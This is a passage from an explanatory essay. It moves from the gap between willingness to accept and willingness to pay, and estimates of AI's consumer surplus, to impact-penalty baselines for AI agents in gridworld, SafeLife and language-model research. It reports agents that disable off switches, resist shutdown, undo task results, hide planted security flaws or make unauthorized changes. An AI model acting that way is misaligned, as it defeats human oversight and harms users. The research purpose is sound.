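Some economists suspected that careless experiments caused the gap. People might exaggerate their selling price as a bargaining tactic, or name large sums because no money would change hands. Horowitz and McConnell found little support for this. The ratios did not differ significantly between experiments with real payments and those with hypothetical ones, and students, the usual experimental subjects, had lower ratios than the general public.

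The evidence conflicts on whether the gap shrinks when a study's method is *incentive-compatible*, meaning that people do best by stating their true value. Horowitz and McConnell found significantly higher ratios in studies that used such methods, while Tuncel and Hammitt, with later studies to draw on, found significantly lower ones. The later result suggests that poor procedure widens the gap, though Tuncel and Hammitt don't think this accounts for all of it.

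They also found a smaller gap when people had experience valuing the good, either in real markets or through repeated trials. Horowitz and McConnell thought the evidence for this was weak. In one experiment they describe, repetition narrowed the gap when people bid in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, but not when a random draw set the price.

Buying and selling may also lead people to think about different things. Burton and colleagues asked 61 people to put buying and selling prices on a lottery ticket with an even chance of £40 or nothing, and write down what influenced them. Coders recorded the possibility of winning as the dominant reason 40 times for buying and 14 times for selling. They recorded regret, such as the thought of selling a ticket that then wins, 23 times for selling and once for buying. Burton and colleagues caution that nobody has shown these differences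 cause the gap in prices.

Lunn and Lunn suggest that people bring habits from real trade into the laboratory. They compared each person's buying and selling prices with the sum that person would choose instead of the good. People who valued the good less set selling prices that were higher relative to that sum, and people who valued it more set buying prices that were lower relative to it. A fixed degree of loss aversion would make these proportions constant. The pattern makes sense if people are looking for a good deal over a series of encounters, since an owner who doesn't much want the good can wait for a buyer who does.

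A lack of close substitutes can explain the largest gaps between people's willingness to accept payment for a loss (WTA) and their willingness to pay for the equivalent gain (WTP). Loss aversion is the best-supported explanation for ordinary goods. Neither explains all the results, so an economist who has measured only WTA can't calculate WTP by applying a standard correction.

### What people would demand to give up AI

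Most people pay nothing for AI chatbots, so sales figures are a poor measure of what the tools are worth to users. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an estimate by the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that generative AI gave Americans about $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024, compared with roughly $7 billion in US revenue for four leading companies. Consumer surplus is normally based on what people would pay, but according to Collis's slides, the survey measured willingness to accept, the payment users would need to give up all generative AI tools for a month.

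Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues repeated the exercise in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), with about 1,500 users in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026. Each person saw one hypothetical offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, and said whether they would accept it to give up all generative AI tools for a month.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
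| Median WTA per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that tracks these figures, puts the total for July 2026 at $183 billion. The number of users kept growing after March, but the value per user fell slightly.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues chose willingness to accept because their respondents already have the tools. Hicks's theory supports the choice, since the payment a person would need to lose AI is also the EV of having gained it. But a WTA has no upper limit, so the researchers had to set one themselves. They fitted a curve in which the share of users who refuse an offer of $p$ dollars is $1/(1+(p/M)^{\beta})$, where $M$ is the median, and took the mean as the area under it up to $500:

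$$\text{mean} = \int_0^{500} \frac{dp}{1+(p/M)^{\beta}}.$$

The 2026 mean and median imply that $\beta$ is about 0.41. For any $\beta$ of 1 or less, the area under the curve grows without limit as the cap rises. With a cap of $1,000, the mean would be about $200 and the yearly total close to $280 billion. Those figures are probably too high, because the curve implies that about 18 percent of users would refuse $500, while only 12 percent did in the survey. The total still depends heavily on a small group who would refuse almost any offer, while half of all users would give up AI for a month for about $11.

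Asking what people would pay for access could give a much lower total. If the average ratio for ordinary private goods, 2.92, also applied to AI, the $172 billion would fall to $59 billion. This estimate is rough because the ratio comes from other goods. The lower total would still be well above the $14.2 billion that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite as worldwide consumer revenue for 2025, so their conclusion that users receive most of the value would still hold.

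The wording also removes the closest substitutes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference between the valuations of people who use several tools and those who use one, possibly because the tools are easy to substitute for each other. A person who gave up only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini or Claude and would presumably want little compensation. By Hanemann's reasoning, taking away all the tools at once should raise the WTA by more than the WTP.

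Reference-dependent preferences also complicate the comparison over time. In a smaller survey of 502 people in December 2024, the median was $0.52. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the later rise is unsurprising given how much the models improved. But people had also had longer to get used to the models, and someone who has come to rely on AI might demand more to give it up even if the models hadn't changed. Asking both new and long-standing users what they would pay and what they would accept could help separate the two causes.

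### Quitting alone and quitting together

A person who accepts $100 to give up AI for a month does so while everyone else keeps using it. Their choice therefore compares the present world with one in which only they lack AI, rather than with a world without AI.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) shows that this difference can reverse the sign of the result. In its experiments on TikTok and Instagram, college students had a financial incentive to answer truthfully. By the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, both platforms made the students better off. But people who stay off a platform can suffer because others are on it, for example by missing out on what their friends are doing. When these effects were included, the benefit became negative. Large shares of active users would prefer the platforms not to exist.

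Suppose a student's well-being is worth $10 when everyone uses a platform, −$40 when only that student is off it, and $20 when nobody uses it. The student would need $50 to quit alone but would pay $10 for everyone to quit. These answers are consistent even without loss aversion or an income effect. An economist who asked only about quitting alone would record a benefit of $50 per student, even though each student is $10 worse off than if the platform didn't exist.

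Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked only about quitting alone, so we can't tell from their totals whether AI has the same effect. People who use AI for work valued it more, by about $9 a month at the median. Part of that difference could reflect the disadvantage of falling behind colleagues who still have the tools, which would disappear if everyone stopped. The totals could also understate AI's value. If AI speeds up scientific discovery, even people who never use it benefit, and they would lose that benefit only if everyone stopped.

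## Starting state, inaction and last-step inaction as baselines for an AI agent

The choice of baseline affects how an AI agent under an impact penalty behaves, whereas an economist's choice of comparison for valuing a platform doesn't affect how its users behave. The agent learns to keep its measured effect small by any means the baseline allows. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers built small simulated worlds to find out how agents would do this.

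After each action the agent still receives $r - \beta d$, the task reward minus the weighted deviation of the actual state $s_t$ from the baseline state $s'_t$.

### The three baselines

In these worlds, doing nothing is one of the available actions, and it has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Let $s_t^{(k)}$ be the state at step $t$ if the agent follows its own policy for the first $k$ steps and does nothing after that. The three baselines are

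$$\text{starting state: } s'_t = s_0, \qquad \text{inaction: } s'_t = s_t^{(0)}, \qquad \text{stepwise inaction: } s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}.$$

Here $s_0$ is the state when someone switched the agent on. The inaction baseline removes everything the agent has done since then, and the stepwise inaction baseline removes only its latest action.

Suppose an agent takes a vase off a conveyor belt with its first action and then stays put. Without the agent, the vase would have broken at step 3.

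| | What happened | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Off the belt | On the belt | On the belt | On the belt |
| Step 2 | Off the belt | On the belt | On the belt | Off the belt |
| Step 3 | Off the belt | On the belt | Broken | Off the belt |

From step 2 onward, the stepwise baseline matches what happened, so the agent incurs a penalty for the rescue only once. Under the inaction baseline, the gap between the actual state and the baseline grows at step 3 and remains for the rest of the episode.

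*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline. Krakovna and colleagues use a variant that also compares how the two states would develop if the agent did nothing more, so it also counts breakage that happens a few steps later.

### Three ways to measure the deviation

All three deviation measures depend on what the agent could still do from a given state. Let $N_\pi(x;y)$ be the number of steps it takes to get from state $x$ to state $y$ under policy $\pi$. The *reachability* of $y$ from $x$ is

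$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\,\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}.$$

If the discount factor $\gamma_r$ is 1, this is the best available chance of ever reaching $y$. If $\gamma_r$ is 0.99, each extra step lowers the figure by 1 percent.

*Unreachability* is $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, which measures how hard it is to get from the actual state to the baseline state. *Relative reachability* looks at every state $s$ in the set $S$ of possible states, and averages the loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

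$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\big).$$

*Attainable utility* replaces the states with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of other goals the agent might have had. If $V_i(s)$ is the most reward it could collect from state $s$ under goal $i$, then

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_i(s'_t) - V_i(s_t)\big|.$$

The formula for relative reachability is *truncated*, meaning that it counts only losses, while the formula for attainable utility is *absolute*, meaning that it counts both losses and gains. Either measure can be written in either form.

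### The experiments

Krakovna and colleagues combined each baseline with each deviation measure and tested the combinations in gridworlds, which are simulations on a grid a few squares across. Their agents learned by tabular Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimated long-run rewards for each action in each state and corrects it by trial and error. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. The results are averages over 20 random seeds. A score of 1 means the agent behaved as the designers wanted, and 0 means it showed the bad behavior that the gridworld was designed to reveal.

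For each penalty in each world, they tried eight values of the weight $\beta$ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. A penalty that failed did so at all eight weights, which is strong evidence against it. Success is weaker evidence in a penalty's favor, because a designer outside the laboratory wouldn't have the hidden score to tune against.

### Taking the sushi

In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. An agent with no penalty has no reason to touch the sushi and scores 0.8.

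With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both score 0. Once the person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. That counts as a loss compared with the start, and the agent can prevent it by taking the sushi away. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. It disappears under both inaction baselines, because the person eats the sushi in those baselines too.

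Unreachability passes this test even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent can't restore the starting state whatever it does. The penalty therefore stays at its maximum of 1 and doesn't affect the agent's choices. On the podcast AXRP, Krakovna called the result an artifact of the gridworld. Even if the agent pushes the sushi off the belt, it can't recreate the starting state, with the dish at the start of the belt and the agent where it began.

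### Putting the vase back

The Vase world is the room with the vase on the conveyor belt. The agent gets a reward of 50 for rescuing the vase, moving does not reduce the reward, and the episode lasts 20 steps. All penalties with the starting-state baseline do well here because the vase was whole at the start.

With the inaction baseline, many of the agents rescue the vase, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. The vase would break if the agent never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and incurs a penalty at every remaining step. After collecting the reward of 50, the agent has nothing else to gain, so even a tiny penalty is enough to make it undo the rescue.

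Whether there is any penalty to escape depends on the deviation measure. To illustrate this, suppose there are only three states: vase on the belt, vase off the belt, and vase broken. The agent has rescued the vase, and could put it back in one step, after which it would break three steps later. In the baseline the vase is already broken, so no other state is reachable. The relative reachability penalty per step, before multiplying by $\beta$, is then:

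| | Truncated | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted ($\gamma_r = 1$) | 0 | 0.667 |
| Discounted ($\gamma_r = 0.99$) | 0.013 | 0.676 |

The penalty is zero because the agent can still break the vase, so it has lost no options. With discounting, the four steps needed to break it count as a small loss. The absolute form also penalizes the agent for the two states it has kept reachable by saving the vase.

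The experiments follow the same pattern. The agent leaves the vase alone under undiscounted truncated relative reachability and puts it back under the other three versions. It also leaves the vase alone under undiscounted unreachability, since it could still reach the baseline state. Under truncated discounted attainable utility, it avoids offsetting some of the time, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to incomplete learning. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent avoids offsetting under every measure, because it is penalized for each change only when it makes it.

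### The box, and the off switch

In the Box world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The short route pushes it into a corner, where it stays forever, while a slightly longer route pushes it sideways to where the agent can still move it. After either push, the agent is on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact earlier arrangement. Unreachability is therefore 1 for both routes, and an agent penalized for it takes the short one under all three baselines. With relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent takes the longer route under all three, because a box in the corner makes many more states unreachable.

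Changing the baseline can't fix the Box failure, and changing the deviation measure can fix the Vase failure only in some cases. For relative reachability, the results in the three worlds are:

| | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Vase | Passes | Fails, unless undiscounted and truncated | Passes |
| Box | Passes | Passes | Passes |

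In another test, the episode ends before the agent reaches its goal unless it disables an off switch. Whether it does so depends on both the baseline and the form of the measure. With the inaction baseline, agents disable the switch under the truncated versions of relative reachability and attainable utility, but leave it alone under the absolute versions. An agent that does nothing gets switched off and then can't reach anything, so disabling the switch gives it more options than the baseline, and a truncated measure doesn't count gains. However, the absolute form also discourages changes that people would welcome. In the Vase world, the absolute form made even an undiscounted agent put the vase back.

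Turner and colleagues ran their own comparison, varying one feature of attainable utility at a time. They drew the other goals at random, usually 30, though five were enough. Their Interference test replaces the sushi with a pallet moving toward a person.

| Version | Leaves the off switch alone | Leaves the vase rescued | Leaves the pallet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, absolute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
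| Starting state, absolute | No | Yes | No |
| Inaction, absolute | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction, truncated | No | Yes | Yes |

The two papers report different results for the off switch under the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues found that their agent left the switch alone under every penalty that used this baseline, probably because disabling it is irreversible. Turner and colleagues' agent disabled the switch, which they attribute to effects that arrive too late for the penalty to register. The results may differ because Turner and colleagues' agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, while Krakovna and colleagues' agent learned from experience.

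### When undoing is the right thing to do

Stepwise inaction passes the Vase test by removing every incentive to undo earlier actions, including those the agent should undo. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* discusses an agent that must open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Stepwise inaction penalizes the agent for the future breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty. With an absolute measure, closing the door would add a second penalty because it changes what happens to the vase.

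The paper proposes distinguishing the result of a task from the means to it. The agent should be free to undo the means, such as opening a door, but not the result, such as rescuing a vase. A baseline alone can't distinguish them, because undoing either one looks like a return to the world without the agent.

In 2020, Krakovna and other co-authors suggested keeping the plain inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that it would lose reward by putting the vase back. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* raises three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects that come after the task. Some tasks have no finished state. An agent that keeps receiving reward after the task is done has a reason to avoid being shut down. The paper concludes that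 neither inaction baseline is satisfactory and that the field needs a new one.

### Larger worlds

Gridworlds isolate one bad incentive at a time, but they contain only dozens of states and usually a single thing to damage. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much richer test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbors they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked areas or removing red cells. Green patterns don't affect its reward and are easy to destroy. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random.

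SafeLife scores side effects against inaction. In a chaotic world, a single inaction state is a poor baseline because even a slight disturbance leads to a different state. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore simulate the world for another 1,000 steps after the episode ends, once with the agent's effects and once as if it had never acted. They average where each type of cell tends to be, and calculate how much they would have to move, add or remove to turn one average into the other. The method is still somewhat noisy, so an agent that never touches the yellow cells scores about 0.1 for disturbing them, on a scale where 1 is the maximum possible damage.

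This calculation needs a full simulation of a world without the agent, which an evaluator can run but an agent in training normally can't. Wainwright and Eckersley instead tried a simple penalty in training for each cell that differed from its starting state. It reduced damage somewhat in levels where nothing moved by itself. In levels with spawners, the penalty grew within a few steps whatever the agent did, and performance collapsed. Some agents preferred to destroy the spawners rather than let them produce new cells, which is the sushi problem in a larger world.

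Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility to SafeLife. Computing values for many random goals would have been too slow, so they used just one. They trained a neural network to compress what the agent saw during random exploration into a single number, and used that number as the reward for this goal. The penalty measured how much an action changed the agent's ability to pursue the goal, compared with doing nothing for one step. They compared the penalized agent with one that had no penalty and one that had a starting-state penalty.

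| Task | Side effects with attainable utility, as a share of those with no penalty | Starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Few side effects, lower reward |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Fewer side effects than attainable utility, lower reward |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Far fewer side effects than attainable utility, lower reward |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

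The crude starting-state penalty did surprisingly well on side effects in the first three tasks. Only the agent changes anything in those tasks, so the starting state and the inaction state are nearly the same, and the penalty comes close to the scoring rule itself. In the task with spawners, the two baselines differ, and the agent with the starting-state penalty wandered erratically. The attainable utility agent earned 111 percent of the unpenalized agent's reward in that task. However, Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels used for training, and when they raised the penalty weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

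### Baselines for language-model agents

Today's agents are mostly language models that write code, send email and call other software. Nobody can list all the states such an agent might reach. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the structure of the attainable utility penalty but replace the values of other goals with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models. If $q_i(s,a)$ is overseer $i$'s score for action $a$ in state $s$, and $a_0$ is a cautious baseline action, the penalty is

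$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|.$$

The agent picks the action with the highest utility minus $\lambda\Delta$. Like stepwise inaction, this rule compares alternatives from the present state, so the agent gains nothing by undoing what it did earlier.

Earlier researchers had to guess the penalty weight or tune it. Overman and Bayati adjust it during use:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

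where $\ell_t$ is the harm observed at step $t$, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the user will tolerate and $\eta$ is the step size. The weight rises after a violation and falls slowly otherwise. They prove that the average harm settles at or below $\alpha$, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the baseline action itself never does harm, so someone still has to find a safe baseline.

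They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures with labels for ethical violations such as deception and theft. These games have no option to do nothing, so the baseline was the available action with the fewest violations. The results for one game are:

| Setting | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
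| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the loosest target, the agent broke fewer rules without losing reward. In a second game, a target of 10 percent cut violations from 30.0 to 8.2 percent, but it also cut the reward by about a quarter.

Overman and Bayati also varied the baseline. In a programming test, the agent wrote three solutions to each problem, and half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. They tried four baselines, including the least thorough solution and the one the overseers scored highest on average. With a target of 10 percent, the share of problems where the flawed solution got through ranged only from 9.8 to 11.1 percent.

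They take this as a sign that the method doesn't depend on finding the perfect baseline. But the controller keeps changing the weight until the rate of harm matches the target, so we should expect a similar rate under every baseline. A poor baseline could still affect how many problems the agent solves, which the comparison doesn't report. With their standard baseline and the same target, the agent solved 15.3 percent of the problems, compared with 29.0 percent with no penalty.

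Penalties of this kind are still unusual for language-model agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects during evaluation. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 take that approach, and neither uses a world without the agent as its reference point.

In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) had nine language models drive simulated tractors to harvest corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took 2 units from a supply of about 200. The comparison is therefore between two actions whose fuel use is known. One model drove over 0.4 percent of the animals and another over 98.8 percent. All of them avoided rocks, which damage the tractor, so they understood the controls. The instructions had a large effect. When the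 researchers removed the line asking for moral conduct, all six of the reasoning models they compared drove over more than 84 percent of the animals.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects against what the user has authorized. Each of its 201 tasks, which involve email, calendars and support tickets, lists the changes the agent may make. Any other change counts as collateral damage. Across 11 models, 15.2 percent of all runs included at least one unauthorized change, as did 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8 percent for ambiguous requests, such as forwarding a colleague's email when two messages have the same subject. These tasks authorize no changes because the agent should ask first, so the reference point is the same as doing nothing.

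An authorization list avoids a problem that all three older baselines share. If a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting and it cancels the whole series, an inaction baseline counts the requested cancellation as an effect too, and the designer has to set $\beta$ so that the reward outweighs it. With a list, the requested cancellation isn't penalized. But someone has to write a list for every task, and the list covers only permission, so an authorized change that turns out badly doesn't count. The benchmark also checks every change the agent makes along the way. An agent that cancels the wrong meeting and then restores it has made two unauthorized changes, even though the calendar ends up as it began.

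## What doing nothing means as time passes

Inaction is easy to specify in a gridworld, where "stay put" is one of the agent's actions. Elsewhere it is much less clear what counts as doing nothing. Krakovna said on AXRP that this could be an obstacle to using impact penalties in realistic settings.

Suppose a person driving along a winding road hands control to an AI agent, and ten minutes later we ask how the agent has changed things. "If the agent had done nothing" could mean any of the following:

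| Meaning of doing nothing | What happens to the car |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever switched the agent on | The person keeps driving |
| The agent took over and never acted | The car left the road at the first bend, ten minutes ago |
| The agent stops acting now | The car leaves the road at the next bend |
| The agent skips one step, then drives on | The car drifts slightly and recovers |
| The agent follows a safe routine | The car stays in its lane |

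Armstrong and Levinstein compare the agent's effects with a world where nobody succeeds in switching it on. Marklund and colleagues do much the same, giving the world without an agent a table of probabilities for what happens next that is separate from the tables for the agent's possible actions. The gridworld experiments instead assume that the agent is present but idle. The two assumptions usually give the same result in a gridworld, but they differ in the car because the person let go of the wheel when handing over control. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* uses such a takeover to show that even inaction from the start can be an unsafe baseline.

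Naiff and Goel see an advantage in comparing an agent's actions with what would happen if it stopped acting now, because this requires only a prediction, whereas a baseline of inaction from the start requires reconstructing a past that never happened. But if the agent is driving a car around a bend, stopping now would lead to a crash, so its actions would be compared with a crash.

### When the default is a crash

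If doing nothing would lead to a terrible outcome, almost anything the agent does looks harmless by comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. At any moment, the car would crash if the agent did nothing, so under a stepwise inaction baseline the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

Here is an illustration. Suppose 100 things remain possible after careful driving, 90 after the agent spills the coffee, and 10 after a crash. The things that remain possible after a crash are also possible after a spill, and those possible after a spill are also possible after careful driving. If we count the differences, the penalties are:

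| Baseline and measure | Careful driving | Spilled coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Crash, counting only losses | 0 | 0 |
| Crash, counting losses and gains | 90 | 80 |
| Following the road, either measure | 0 | 10 |

If the measure counts both losses and gains, the agent lowers its penalty by spilling the coffee, because the spill makes the outcome slightly more like a crash.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better baseline, but note that such a routine is hard to define without tailoring it to the task. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* considers having experts design a safe policy for each setting, which takes time and isn't always feasible. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a contract fix the safe default in advance.

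### Two futures for a falling vase

Stepwise inaction has another difficulty with effects that take time. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building at step 1, and the vase lands at step 4. At each step, the baseline removes only the agent's latest action:

| | What happened | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Falling | In the agent's hand |
| Step 2 | Falling | Falling |
| Step 3 | Falling | Falling |
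| Step 4 | Broken | Broken |

A deviation measure that counts broken vases is zero at every step, because the vase is still whole at step 1 and the broken vase is part of the default by step 4.

The remedy is to compare two predicted futures as soon as the agent acts. An *inaction rollout* is what would follow from a given state if the agent did nothing more. After the agent lets go of the vase, one rollout starts from the actual state, and the vase falls and breaks. Another starts from the baseline state, where the agent is still holding the vase, and the vase stays whole. The two futures differ in whether the vase breaks, so the agent incurs the penalty when it lets go.

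Someone still has to decide how far ahead to look. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later time, which is simple but misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step $k$, with weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$ that add up to 1. A lasting loss that begins $n$ steps ahead then has a total weight of

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=n}^{\infty}\gamma^k = \gamma^n.$$

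If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a loss three steps away counts for 73 percent of an immediate one, and a loss thirty steps away for 4 percent. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the figures are 97 and 74 percent. The choice of $\gamma$ therefore affects how much reason an agent has to avoid slow damage.

Looking further ahead creates a problem in chaotic environments, where tiny differences grow. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* points out that ordinary movement could then lead to a very different future from standing still, for example by changing the weather. Any action would carry a high penalty, so the agent would do nothing. Lowering the penalty weight would let it act but also do real harm. The problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting the consequences of their actions.

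A rollout also assumes that the agent will never act again, which affects the result. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar choice in studying when a reviewer should check an AI agent's proposed actions, such as canceling a customer's order. The experiments randomize whether to intervene at each eligible point. The paper then estimates the effect of one review if later reviews remain random, the effect of one review if no others follow, and the effect of a whole reviewing policy compared with never reviewing.

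The effect of an action can differ a lot depending on what happens later. Suppose an agent makes a mistake that will ruin its task, and either of two reviews would catch it. If the later review won't happen, the earlier one raises the chance of success from 0 to 1. If a coin toss decides whether the later review happens, the earlier one raises the chance only from 0.5 to 1. Doing both reviews raises it from 0 to 1, the same as doing either one alone. Sawarni and colleagues warn that adding up the effects of single interventions does not generally give the effect of a policy.

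The same caution applies to stepwise penalties. Their sum over an agent's actions need not match the effect of everything the agent did.

### The open door and the red light

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) shows how this goes wrong. In one example, an agent going shopping has no reason to close the front door because it already incurred the penalty for the broken vase when it opened the door.

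In her other example, an agent has to drive a car along a straight road. It must accelerate to start, and the car then keeps moving at a constant speed unless the agent does something. There is a red light ahead, and a pedestrian is crossing the road. The agent could stop at the light and then accelerate again.

To see how the penalties add up, suppose hitting the pedestrian counts as 10 and nothing else counts.

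| | Stepwise inaction, counting only losses | Stepwise inaction, counting losses and gains | Inaction from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the red light | 10 | 10 | 10 at every step after the collision |
| Stop, then drive on | 10 | 20 | 0 |

Under stepwise inaction, the agent receives the penalty of 10 when it accelerates, because the rollout from the moving car ends in a collision and the rollout from the parked car doesn't. Once the car is moving, the collision is the default, so stopping doesn't reduce the agent's penalty. If the measure also counts gains, stopping adds another penalty of 10 because the pedestrian survives.

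The agent incurs the penalty when it sets off, and nothing it does later can undo it. If the penalty is larger than the reward for arriving, the agent never sets off, even though it could make the trip safely. If the reward is larger, the agent sets off and has no reason to stop at the light.

Inaction from the start avoids this, because in that baseline the car is still parked and the pedestrian is unharmed. But it also leads to offsetting again, as in the Vase world. A baseline that never rewards undoing can't reward the agent for undoing a danger it set in motion, so Krakovna describes a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting.

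### Rewarding a task that stays done

Krakovna still prefers inaction from the start as the baseline, with a reward that continues for as long as the task stays done. A designer can't list everything an agent shouldn't do, but can reasonably be expected to describe what a completed task looks like.

The three-state vase example shows how large the reward must be. Under the discounted absolute measure, the agent is penalized $0.676\beta$ per step for keeping the vase safe once the baseline vase has broken. If the agent earns 1 for every step the vase is whole, putting the vase back is better for the agent only if $\beta$ is above about 1.48, so the designer still has to keep $\beta$ below that limit.

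For designers who can't use such a reward, Krakovna suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. Taking the vase off the belt earns a reward, so the baseline restarts with the vase off the belt, and putting it back becomes a deviation. Opening the front door earns nothing, so the baseline is still the house with the door shut, and the agent benefits from closing it. This variant still needs rollouts at each restart and at the end of the task to catch delayed effects. It also assumes that rewards are rare and tied to the task's results. If the agent received a small reward for progress at every step, the baseline would restart every time and become stepwise inaction again.

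Using inaction from the start as the baseline also creates a technical problem. Standard learning methods work best if the penalty depends only on the current and previous states, but this baseline also depends on how much time has passed. Krakovna suggests drawing one baseline state at random from the inaction rollout, or calculating a single penalty at the beginning by comparing a rollout of the agent's policy with an inaction rollout. A commenter objected that the single penalty would depend on the agent's entire policy. Krakovna replied that one could sample a rollout of random length, but conceded that this requires a complete model of the environment. An inaction rollout requires only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

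Other commenters asked whether a baseline should include a judgment of what ought to happen. Adam Shimi noted that the default is sometimes good and sometimes something the agent should prevent, as with the pedestrian. Krakovna answered that the baseline is only meant to filter out effects the agent didn't cause, and that specifying what should happen would usually require human input for each environment. Shimi also suggested comparing each possible next state with the present one, since a death is a bigger change than braking. Turner liked the idea but thought it would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown, because an agent that is running now would count being switched off as a very large change.

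Armstrong drew a different lesson from the red light. He thought a penalty needs to take account of what things are, since killing a pedestrian is bad but making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the deviation measure can handle this, because hitting a pedestrian eliminates more options. Koen Holtman doubted that counting lost options could reproduce how people weigh the lives of humans, cats and pigeons. Turner partly agreed, and added that breaking a vase on the other side of the planet would never affect an agent's own options. A better definition of inaction wouldn't answer these objections, because they concern the deviation measure.

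Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a limited number of steps and compares it with doing nothing over the same period. The agent would then have a reason to close the door it had just opened, but no reason to reverse something it did years ago. They consider reversing old changes more dangerous because other people may have made decisions based on them. If an agent built a bridge and people then bought homes on the far side, taking the bridge down would not restore their earlier situation. However, the agent could still undo the result of its task within the period, and the comparison would miss harm that came after the period ended.

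### Paying for fewer choices

In the same discussion, Armstrong argued that the stepwise penalty is *time-inconsistent*, meaning that the agent's preferences now conflict with those it will have later. Such an agent may pay to restrict its own later choices, and someone could exploit this by selling it restrictions.

His example is a robot on a grid with a blue button and a red button. The robot earns a reward $r$ the first time it stands on the blue one. Its penalty is attainable utility with a single other goal, which would pay $p$ for standing on the red one. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor, moving from $n$ squares away from the red button to $m$ squares away costs

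$$p\,|\gamma^n - \gamma^m|.$$

The robot starts 7 squares from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps, passes within 3 squares of the red button, and ends 7 squares from it. The penalties on this route add up to $2p(\gamma^3-\gamma^7)$. A detour takes 46 steps and goes as far as 30 squares from the red button, for a total penalty of $2p(\gamma^7-\gamma^{30})$.

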